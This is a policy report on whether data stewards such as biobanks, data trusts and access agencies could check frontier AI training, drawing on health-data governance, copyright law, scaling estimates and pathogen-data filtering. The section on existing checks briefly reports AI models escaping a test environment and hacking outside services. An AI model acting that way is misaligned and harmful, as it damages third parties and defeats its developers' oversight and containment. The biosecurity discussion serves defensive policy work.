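# Independent data stewards as a check on frontier AI training

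## Data stewards and where they could check a training run

A data steward is a body that decides, on behalf of other people, who may use data and on what terms. Biobanks, hospitals and statistical offices use stewards so that researchers can study sensitive records without the records being available to anyone who asks. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers also need data, and a steward that holds some of it might be able to refuse access or set terms before they train a new model. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that build them still largely decide for themselves whether to train them.

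### Where data enters a training run

A frontier AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. A training run is the computation that sets those strengths, called weights or parameters, from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages that often overlap.

The developer first collects and cleans the data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been adapted to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a developer might use a large collection of radiological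 images to make a general model better at reading scans. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards the outputs that the model should produce more often. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

An outsider can say no only where the developer has to ask for something.

| Stage | What the developer needs | Who outside the company could refuse |
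| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection and pretraining | Vast amounts of text, images and audio, mostly from the open internet, plus some licensed or controlled collections | Publishers, archives and stewards, each for its own collection; no single body for the web as a whole |
| Fine-tuning | Smaller specialised datasets, such as medical images or expert demonstrations | The steward or owner of that dataset |
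| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | People's judgements of the model's answers | The workers and contractors who supply the ratings |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Problems with answers that software can mark | Often nobody, since the developer can write or generate the problems |
| Updates after release | User feedback and recent facts | Users, database owners and privacy regulators |

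These openings differ greatly in value. A set of hospital scans may have one lawful source, while the open web has millions of owners, none of whom can block a pretraining run alone. Recent progress has also shifted towards the lower rows of the table. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use. This shift probably helps the holders of small expert datasets, but it does little for anyone who hopes to stop a run by withholding bulk text.

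Developers can also get around a steward's refusal by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it requires a stronger model to copy, but it lets developers behind the frontier catch up without asking any steward.

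### Kinds of steward and kinds of power

Stewards differ mainly in where their authority comes from. An access committee reviews requests to use a controlled dataset and approves, refuses or amends them, usually on behalf of the organisation that holds the data. UK Biobank, a British charity with genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers, has such a committee. The trustees of a data trust owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people the data concern or to another named group. A statutory access agency gets its power from legislation. Finland's Findata, for example, issues permits for the research use of health and social care records.

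A steward of any form may have the power to veto, to set conditions, or only to advise. Suppose a developer asks for a million hospital scans to fine-tune a model. If the steward refuses and no comparable scans exist elsewhere, the refusal acts as a veto because the run cannot go ahead as designed. If the developer can buy similar scans from another hospital group or generate convincing artificial ones, the refusal only causes delay and expense. The possibility of substitute data is a persistent weakness of any check that works through data.

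The steward might instead agree on binding conditions, such as that the developer may use the scans only to detect cancer, or may not release the finished model. The steward normally writes these conditions into an access agreement, which is its contract with the user. Advice, by contrast, is not binding, as in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. There, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

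### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it removed names and other direct identifiers from its files and let approved applicants download them to their own computers. The applicants' institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, UK Biobank's version of the access agreement, which required them to delete the files when the project ended. Once a copy is on someone else's computer, the steward depends heavily on the institution keeping that promise.

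The alternative is a secure data environment (also called a trusted research environment), a controlled computing platform where approved users analyse records without taking them away. *Trusted Research* (2020), from the national research institute Health Data Research UK, described a "decisive pivot" towards this model. UK Biobank introduced its platform in 2020 and made it the default route to its data in mid-2024.

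British stewards generally organise such access around the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed and that UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* dates to 2020 in many other research environments. The Bennett Institute, an Oxford group whose OpenSAFELY platform analyses National Health Service (NHS) records, sets out the questions an assessor should ask in Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). In outline they are:

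- Safe data: could someone identify individuals in the dataset?
- Safe projects: is the proposed use lawful, sensible and, for NHS data, in the public interest?
- Safe people: do the users have the right training, and do they understand their duties?
- Safe settings: do technical controls limit who can reach the data and what they can do with it?
- Safe outputs: does any risk remain in the results that leave the platform?

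HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* treats the five safes as adjustable controls, so a steward holding very detailed records might compensate with a stricter setting or a shorter list of users. Four of the five mainly concern confidentiality. Only the question about projects covers whether anyone should do the work at all, so a check on frontier training would have to rely mostly on that question.

A failure at UK Biobank shows how the controls depend on one another. In April 2026 sellers offered participants' de-identified data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), in two of the three cases a person who was not registered on the approved project used a registered colleague's account to export records. The platform restricted downloads of individual records but let researchers export their results, and it did not inspect files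 before they left, a control known as an output check or airlock. A lapse in the "people" control therefore led to a leak through "outputs". An airlock matters even more for AI, because the trained model is itself a file that its developers will want to export.

### How the data trust idea developed

The Five Safes help a steward judge requests but don't specify whose interests the steward should serve. The idea of the data trust grew out of that question.

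In a common-law trust, a trustee holds something of value and must manage it for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. In *The Problem with Privacy*, the legal scholar Edwards (2004) compared companies that collect personal data to trustees and the people who supply it to beneficiaries. As a practical measure, Edwards proposed a "privacy tax" on the profits of data collectors, which could pay for no-fault compensation and better enforcement.

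After the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, shared the data of 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed in *Data Trusts* (2016) that people place rights over their data with trustees who would bargain on their behalf. One person's refusal has little effect on a large company, but a trust with enough members could have bargaining power. Lawrence's precedent was the Victorian land society, which bought large estates and divided them among members so that each owned enough property to vote. *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), a version published in The Guardian within days, compared existing arrangements to feudalism.

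A year later, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti used the term for a nearly opposite purpose, getting more data to developers. They were reviewing the AI industry for the British government, and their first recommendation, in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), defined data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for secure and mutually beneficial data exchange. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* lists three pilots that followed: one on the illegal wildlife trade, one on food waste and one in the London borough of Greenwich.

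Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), doubted that such frameworks had anything in common with legal trusts. They also rejected the idea of data collectors acting as trustees. A trustee owes undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries, and a company that profits from their data has a conflict of interest from the start. They proposed instead a variety of trusts with independent trustees, and people could choose a trust and switch to another. If a beneficiary complained, the trustees would have to prove that they had acted properly.

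Delacroix and Lawrence also explain that a trust has power over a user of data if it can both supply its members' data and take it back. European law only partly supports taking data back, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to erasure in certain circumstances and with significant exceptions. They were writing about profiling and manipulation, not dangerous AI capabilities, but a later proposal for a public data trust applies the idea to the training data of large models.

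### The checks that exist in December 2026

The main existing check is a company's own safety framework, a document in which the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits to safeguards when a model crosses one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but described risk management as largely voluntary. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. Singhal's argument is conceptual and does not establish how well the frameworks work.

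Events in the summer of 2026 fit Singhal's description, as OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself whether to pause training. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it need not pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put a check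 at the right moment, though OpenAI presented its guidelines as early ones and full safety cases as an aspiration.

Governments have mostly added duties to disclose and report. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents, but Singhal points out that it creates no new liability for harm. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. All providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their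 providers.

The amount of computation used in training determines which models fall under the stricter rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer that expects to cross the AI Act's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may continue training in the meantime. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker, Corona and colleagues (2024) argue that such thresholds leave a loophole, because a smaller model with very good data can perform as well as a larger one.

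None of these three laws requires a developer to get an outside body's permission before starting a run. The United States also had no general power to halt a run in August 2026, when lawmakers were still working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). European privacy law comes closest to letting an authority refuse a run in advance. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban a particular use of personal data, and Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the authority beforehand if its plans carry a high risk that it cannot reduce. Such a ban could make a run unlawful as designed. But it covers only the personal data in the run, and the authority's task is to protect the people in the dataset, regardless of what the finished model can do.

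A steward's refusal would therefore come earlier than most existing checks, and from someone other than the developer, but it would be easier to evade than a control on chips. Singhal notes that people can copy data without using it up and can increasingly synthesise it, whereas the computing needed for frontier training can be detected and measured. But computing records show only that a run took place, not what data it used, so Singhal wants the two kinds of control to work together, backed by national oversight and licensing.

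### Why the evidence comes mainly from health research

No steward has a long record of governing frontier training, so the evidence has to come from a field where stewards have worked under pressure for years. Health research provides the most evidence. Its committees receive applications from strangers, its access agreements bind institutions in other countries, and its platforms have had to handle large datasets and ingenious users. It has also produced public accounts of failure, including the unusually frank UK Biobank report.

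Health researchers mostly build models far smaller than frontier systems, such as tools that estimate one risk or read one type of image, using the modest computing that a secure platform provides. A leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Even Foresight, which researchers trained on NHS records from across England until NHS England paused the work in 2025, was small compared with the frontier models of the time. Losing access to a biobank may end an academic team's whole project, but a frontier developer can often use other data. Health stewards also look mainly for harm to the people in the records, so a project that produced a dangerously capable model without exposing anyone's record could pass most of their tests.

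## Testing whether the steward controls data a developer needs

A steward's refusal matters only if it costs the developer something. Anyone planning such a check should estimate that cost before choosing a legal form or appointing a committee. A developer that meets a refusal can train without the data, obtain the same data elsewhere, or make or buy a replacement. It will usually take the cheapest route, so the steward's leverage cannot exceed what that route costs:

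leverage ≤ min(V, C, S)

Here V is the value the developer loses by going without the data, C is the cost of getting a copy without the steward's consent (including any likely legal penalty), and S is the cost of a substitute. If any one of these is low, the steward's refusal is ineffective, so the data have to be valuable, excludable (the holder can in practice keep others from using them) and hard to replace.

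Suppose a steward holds the only copies of 10,000 medical cases with specialists' annotations, and a developer expects to earn $100 million by training on them. If the developer can commission similar cases for $2,000 each, replacing the set would cost $20 million, so the developer will accept the steward's conditions only if they cost less than that. A veto requires far more leverage, because every way of proceeding without the steward's consent must be unlawful, impossible or so expensive that the training run is no longer worth doing.

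### What goes into a frontier model in 2026

The best public evidence comes from the training-content summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and more than a billion images. OpenAI also used more than a million hours each of audio and video.

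OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot respectively, which are programs that visit websites and copy what they find.

Anthropic and OpenAI both obtain private datasets from third parties, though neither names them. Anthropic has commercial licences with rights holders and has acquired physical texts. OpenAI says its broader partnerships may include access to unpublished material such as archives, and that it does not pursue partnerships solely for data that are already public. This suggests OpenAI makes deals mainly for data its crawler cannot reach.

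Users also supply training data. OpenAI may train on people's sessions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback, and may add data from its own employees' use of internal models.

OpenAI and its suppliers also create data on purpose, for instance by working with experienced professionals on examples of office work. Barber and Denain describe this trade in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. The suppliers sell reinforcement learning environments, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for a model to attempt and software that grades the results. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments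 in a year.

Finally, models generate training data for other models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to do this, along with specialised models for areas where data are scarce. Anthropic used some models that it has not put on the market.

Neither company discloses how much of its data comes from each source. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries, had found 80 of them by December 2026 and judged that another 46 models lacked one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab gave both the GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 summaries a D+ for usefulness. Outsiders can therefore apply the leverage test to types of data, but seldom to a particular collection.

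| Source | Value to the developer | Can an outsider withhold it? | Can the developer replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | Great in total, tiny for most single sites | Only weakly, through opt-outs and lawsuits | Easily for one site, hardly for the whole web |
| Licensed and private collections | Often high, or the developer would not seek a deal | Yes, while no other copies circulate | Only if a comparable collection exists |
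| User data | Useful evidence of what people ask for | Each user can opt out, but the company holds the rest | Yes, from its other users |
| Expert-made tasks | High, and a growing expense | Experts can decline the work | Usually, by hiring other experts |
| Machine-generated data | High where software can check the answers | Rarely, since developers use their own models | Yes, by generating more |

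Licensed and private collections give a steward its best chance, and controlled health records belong in that group.

### Common Crawl and the open web

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, is in effect a steward because it decides which pages to collect, stores them and publishes terms of use. However, it places almost no restrictions on access. Anyone can download the archive without applying, stating a purpose or proving who they are. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) classes such shared online resources as non-excludable and lists Common Crawl among the non-profits on which generative models rely.

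Site owners can try to keep their pages out of the archive with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers are asked to avoid, but crawlers can ignore it. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl disregarded paywalls and blocks. OpenAI says that when it uses public web datasets, it looks for opt-outs addressed to GPTBot and applies them where it can. OpenAI may therefore still exclude a newspaper's articles after Common Crawl has collected them, but only because it chooses to honour the opt-out.

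If Common Crawl's directors began to require approval for commercial training, frontier training would not change much, because the large developers could keep using old copies of the archive and crawl new pages themselves. In the test, C would be little more than the cost of crawling. The restriction would probably most affect universities and small companies, which cannot easily crawl the web.

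### What the law lets an owner refuse

Courts could make it easier to keep developers from using published material by increasing the penalties for ignoring a refusal. In the United States, whether a developer is liable depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on November 5 that the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

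The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over pirated books. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but could not use illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the authors will receive about $3,000 per book, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026). A second judge gave final approval in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records that several appeals followed.

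The sum is large, but the ruling on purchased books makes a publisher's refusal less effective, because a developer can buy a copy of any book on sale. The physical texts in Anthropic's summary are consistent with buying copies. Piracy cost Anthropic about $3,000 a book, while lawfully buying and scanning a copy costs roughly the cover price plus the scanning.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same month, June 2025, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for the developer. He found that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both decisions addressed particular uses on the evidence before the court. Neither therefore gives developers a general licence.

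An owner's refusal to license its data did hold up in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, was building a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross had then obtained Westlaw content through a contractor. It also argued that Ross could instead have worked from the judicial opinions it already had.

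In February 2025 the trial judge, Bibas (2025), revised his 2023 opinion and ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) highlights his reasoning that harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself trained anything on the material. An owner with a working licensing scheme may therefore be in a stronger position to enforce a refusal.

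The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling's reach is uncertain. The judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

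Even this victory would have been a poor check on training, because Ross had copied the material and developed its tool before the courts ruled, and the company was defunct by the time of the appeal. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a lawsuit that slow would compensate the owner without affecting the training run.

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Owners of online content can do this in a machine-readable form. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a code of practice that includes commitments to respect these opt-outs, and both describe robots.txt as a main way of respecting them. OpenAI says it designed its crawler, GPTBot, to obey the file. Anthropic's crawler,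 ClaudeBot, does so "where appropriate", a phrase that Anthropic does not define.

The opt-out has practical gaps. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, a decade before it announced GPTBot and told site owners how to block it. A robots.txt file also governs only one website, so a newspaper cannot use it to protect copies of its articles posted elsewhere. And owners struggle to check whether a developer complied. No provider in AIAL's August assessment had listed the specific websites it crawled. The European Commission will not audit the content behind the training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

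Stewards of unpublished records depend less on copyright. It does not protect bare facts such as a blood pressure reading, but a steward can keep the records behind a login and bind its users by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers respect password protection. The steward loses this control if copies escape. UK Biobank's collection is valuable, but after years of downloads and the 2026 leak, it can't be certain that a determined developer would have to ask it for the data.

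### What a missing slice of text costs

The best-known formula for estimating V, at least for bulk text, comes from an older study. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and fitted an equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data and computing, and A is a constant. If a steward withholds text and the model stays the same size, only the last term changes.

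With 15 trillion training tokens, the part of the predicted loss that depends on the amount of data is about 0.0840. If owners withhold 5% of the text, leaving 14.25 trillion tokens, it rises to about 0.0852. This increase of 0.0012 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 0.12%. A steward that withheld 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of the total, would raise the predicted loss by only about 0.00002.

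These figures illustrate the shape of the relationship and are not a forecast for a 2026 model. Hoffmann and colleagues used at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the example, and their equation covers only pretraining. Still, the figures show why holders of ordinary text have so little power.

The formula is a bad guide for unusual data because it treats all tokens as interchangeable and gives the average loss over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns a rare disease, and one steward holds the only good records of it. Without those records, the model's loss on that subject might rise by one point, which would cut the probability it typically gives to the correct token by almost two-thirds. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001, so a developer tracking it would hardly notice a problem that would be obvious to a doctor using the model.

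Specialist data can also have more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The steward of a unique collection may therefore be able to deny a developer one capability even though it cannot stop the whole training run. The developer of a general-purpose assistant may accept that gap. Denying access to laboratory measurements of dangerous pathogens is important because the missing capability might be the one that worries a safety regulator.

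### How far developers can make a substitute

A shortage of text would make each remaining archive more valuable and strengthen its owner if developers had no alternative, but they have added sources that they can expand themselves. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported Epoch AI's forecast that developers could exhaust the internet's high-quality language data as soon as 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's use of synthetic data as increasing.

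*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) concluded that a data trust for AI training would lose bargaining power as methods for replacing human data with model output improved, and that it might be best to set one up early. In one experiment it cites, researchers replaced human feedback with feedback from a model during fine-tuning and got answers that were both more helpful and less harmful. In another, synthetic pretraining data gave a large part of the benefit of human data. As of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic generate text and images for training, although neither says how much.

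The method works best where software can check the result, as in mathematics. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that experimental science is harder because some of the data it needs must come from the physical world. Scientists rarely publish their failed attempts, discussions or reasons for changing an experiment, and a model cannot learn whether an invented measurement is right unless someone runs the test. Structured laboratory logs and simulations could reduce these problems, but until they do, whoever holds the original logs has data that is hard to reproduce.

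Health records also vary in how easily a developer can replace them. A developer can generate a plausible doctor's letter or pay clinicians to write one, but twenty years of true outcomes for patients who took a particular drug exist only where someone followed those patients and recorded what happened. The developer might still be able to use another country's records instead.

Developers can also buy substitutes for data they are refused. A company that owns popular software knows its product best and can refuse to let AI agents use it. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. But developers can train on replicas instead. Barber and Denain report that a simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. These replicas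 lack the behaviour of real customers, and one laboratory researcher complained that many are too buggy to be useful. Still, the software company's refusal may cost a developer no more than a few hundred thousand dollars, which would limit the company's leverage over this kind of training.

Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. A steward that merely makes data more expensive is unlikely to deter a company with that budget. Two founders of supplier companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, but an exclusive deal keeps the data from the buyer's competitors and doesn't restrain the buyer.

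### Withholding data together

If one owner's refusal has little effect, many owners might refuse together. In a data strike, people stop supplying data, or withdraw what they can, until a company changes its behaviour. Collective bargaining for information is more permanent. Writers, users or institutions appoint a representative to negotiate terms for all of them, much as a trade union negotiates wages.

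The formula from 2022 gives some support to the idea, because the damage grows faster than the share of text withheld:

| Share of 15 trillion tokens withheld | Predicted rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0012 |
| 10% | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.018 |
| 80% | 0.048 |
| 90% | 0.076 |

Increasing the share of text withheld from 80% to 90% does about eleven times as much damage as withholding the first 10%. A strike over bulk text therefore has to be very large before it hurts a developer, and the people who join early achieve little. This makes a strike hard to start and tempting to abandon, since owners who keep selling can charge more while others hold out. Competition law may also restrict independent businesses from agreeing on prices.

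Chan and colleagues propose a national public trust as a way to reach the necessary scale. The trust would gather web text into its own dataset and invite users of sites with restrictive terms to join. Governments could encourage people to transfer their data from companies such as Google, or require the companies to transfer it. Groups of workers who rate models' answers could contribute their ratings. The trust would then license the whole collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and could ask for audits or limits on access to the finished model.

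The trust's weak point is that a developer could still collect most of the same web pages itself. Chan and colleagues consider it infeasible to ban web scraping, which researchers and archivists also need. They therefore rely on developers promising to use only the trust's data, with technical checks to verify the promise and a mix of incentives and regulation to get developers to make it. Under this design, most of the leverage over web text would come from the government, and the trust would mainly administer it.

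A strike also cannot remove the old crawls that developers keep, or undo the training of existing models on text whose owners may now object. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to write training data for GPT-6 Astra, some of the benefit of that older text probably passed to the new model. New refusals would mainly limit access to data about recent events and new research, and to kinds of data not used to train earlier models.

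Huang and Siddarth suggest shared ownership structures in which individuals or communities provide fine-tuning data. A community with rare expertise needs far fewer members to put pressure on a developer than a strike over web text does, provided that few other people can do the same work. That condition may be hard to meet even among professionals. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy and that managing them and checking their work was the difficult part.

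Collective refusal looks most promising where a few institutions hold nearly all of one type of data and nobody can manufacture more. For example, four hospital networks with the only long-term records of a disease could withhold all of them, whereas millions of website owners could never do the same with their text. The networks would still need to have kept copies of the records out of circulation, and all four would have to agree to refuse before the developer found one willing to share.

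## Controlling access to pathogen data for biological models

Laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses come closer than most data to passing the leverage test, because they are expensive to make and require expertise that few institutions have. They also bear directly on a capability that worries governments, which is predicting how a virus will change. A model that can do this could help a vaccine designer prepare for the next strain, or help someone else design a more dangerous one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

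### Why a small part of the data matters

Developers train biological AI models on DNA, proteins and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, learns by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's base model learns by predicting the next word. It performs well on the kinds of protein that are common in its training data. If those data contain no viral proteins, its predictions about them have to rely on what viruses have in common with other forms of life.

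Sequence data give the order of the chemical units in a virus's genome or proteins, while functional data record what a particular variant does, such as how well it escapes the immune system. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) consider functional data more worrying, because cells and organisms are so complex that a genome alone reveals little about how a virus spreads or how sick it makes people. They call this an assumption that needs testing. Some models already predict how well viruses replicate from sequences alone, and if these predictions keep improving, a control on functional data would miss much of the risk.

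Viral data are also a small share of biological data, and databases label them by source organism, so a steward or developer can find most of the relevant records without judging each one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used a protein database in which proteins from viruses that infect humans made up 0.11% of the entries. All viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%.

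### What happens when developers leave the data out

Ordinary text is harder to sort, since a dangerous fact may appear in any journal article or web page. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a crude filter would be enough. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the full dataset, and others on a version without documents on dual-use biology, which could be used for both medicine and weapons.

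The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of them. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage, and it classified nearly half of them as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing required for training.

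O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology that is not dangerous itself but stands in for weapons knowledge. A model can often guess the right multiple-choice option from its wording (always picking the longest answer scores 46%), so they removed the questions that other models could guess. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models that received their safeguards after training.

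These questions test whether a model remembers facts, which is only part of what an attacker would need. The models were also small, and they were trained on about a twentieth of the minimum amount of text that OpenAI and Anthropic each report for their current models.

The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the finished model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses survive and multiply. It is hard to say how much of this weakness came from the exclusion without comparing the model to a matching version trained on those genomes.

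Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 for another family of models, ESM-2. They trained versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and had each one rank mutations by their effect. They scored each ranking by its correlation with laboratory measurements, so a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins from the smallest to the largest model | Gain on other proteins |
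| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.196 | about 0.23 |
| Viral proteins removed | 0.071 | about 0.23 |

The filtered models therefore got only about a third of the benefit of greater size on viruses, but nearly all of it elsewhere. Two other 2026 studies that Maiwald and colleagues cite found that filtering also has more effect on language models as they get larger, up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging for efforts to check frontier models, but those are far larger than any model in these experiments.

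The effect was uneven, with the retrovirus family alone accounting for more than three-quarters of the loss in one test of the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

Excluding pathogen data from training is not a durable safeguard by itself, because others can reverse almost all of its effect on protein models like these at modest cost. This matters because some developers have cited filtering as a reason to let anyone download a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the sensitive data may also be necessary.

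In all these experiments, developers or researchers removed data they already had. A steward that withheld the same data should have a similar effect, but only if the developer could not get it elsewhere. Most of the data in the protein study is public, so no steward could withhold it now.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues would add no controls to existing data, but would control the most worrying new data before publication. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by what a model could learn from it. The name is based on laboratory biosafety levels, but the levels on the two scales do not correspond.

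| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, persist or evade detection | Accredited users with hardware keys |
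| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure data environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening beforehand, inside a more closely monitored environment |

Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the restrictions would cover about 1% of biological data, which approved scientists could still access. The piece accompanies an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access," but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously.

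For the upper levels, the proposal adopts the secure data environment used in health research and extends its output checks to dangerous biological content. No one could export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY and similar platforms as evidence that such environments can work at scale, but concede that those platforms have not hosted large AI training runs.

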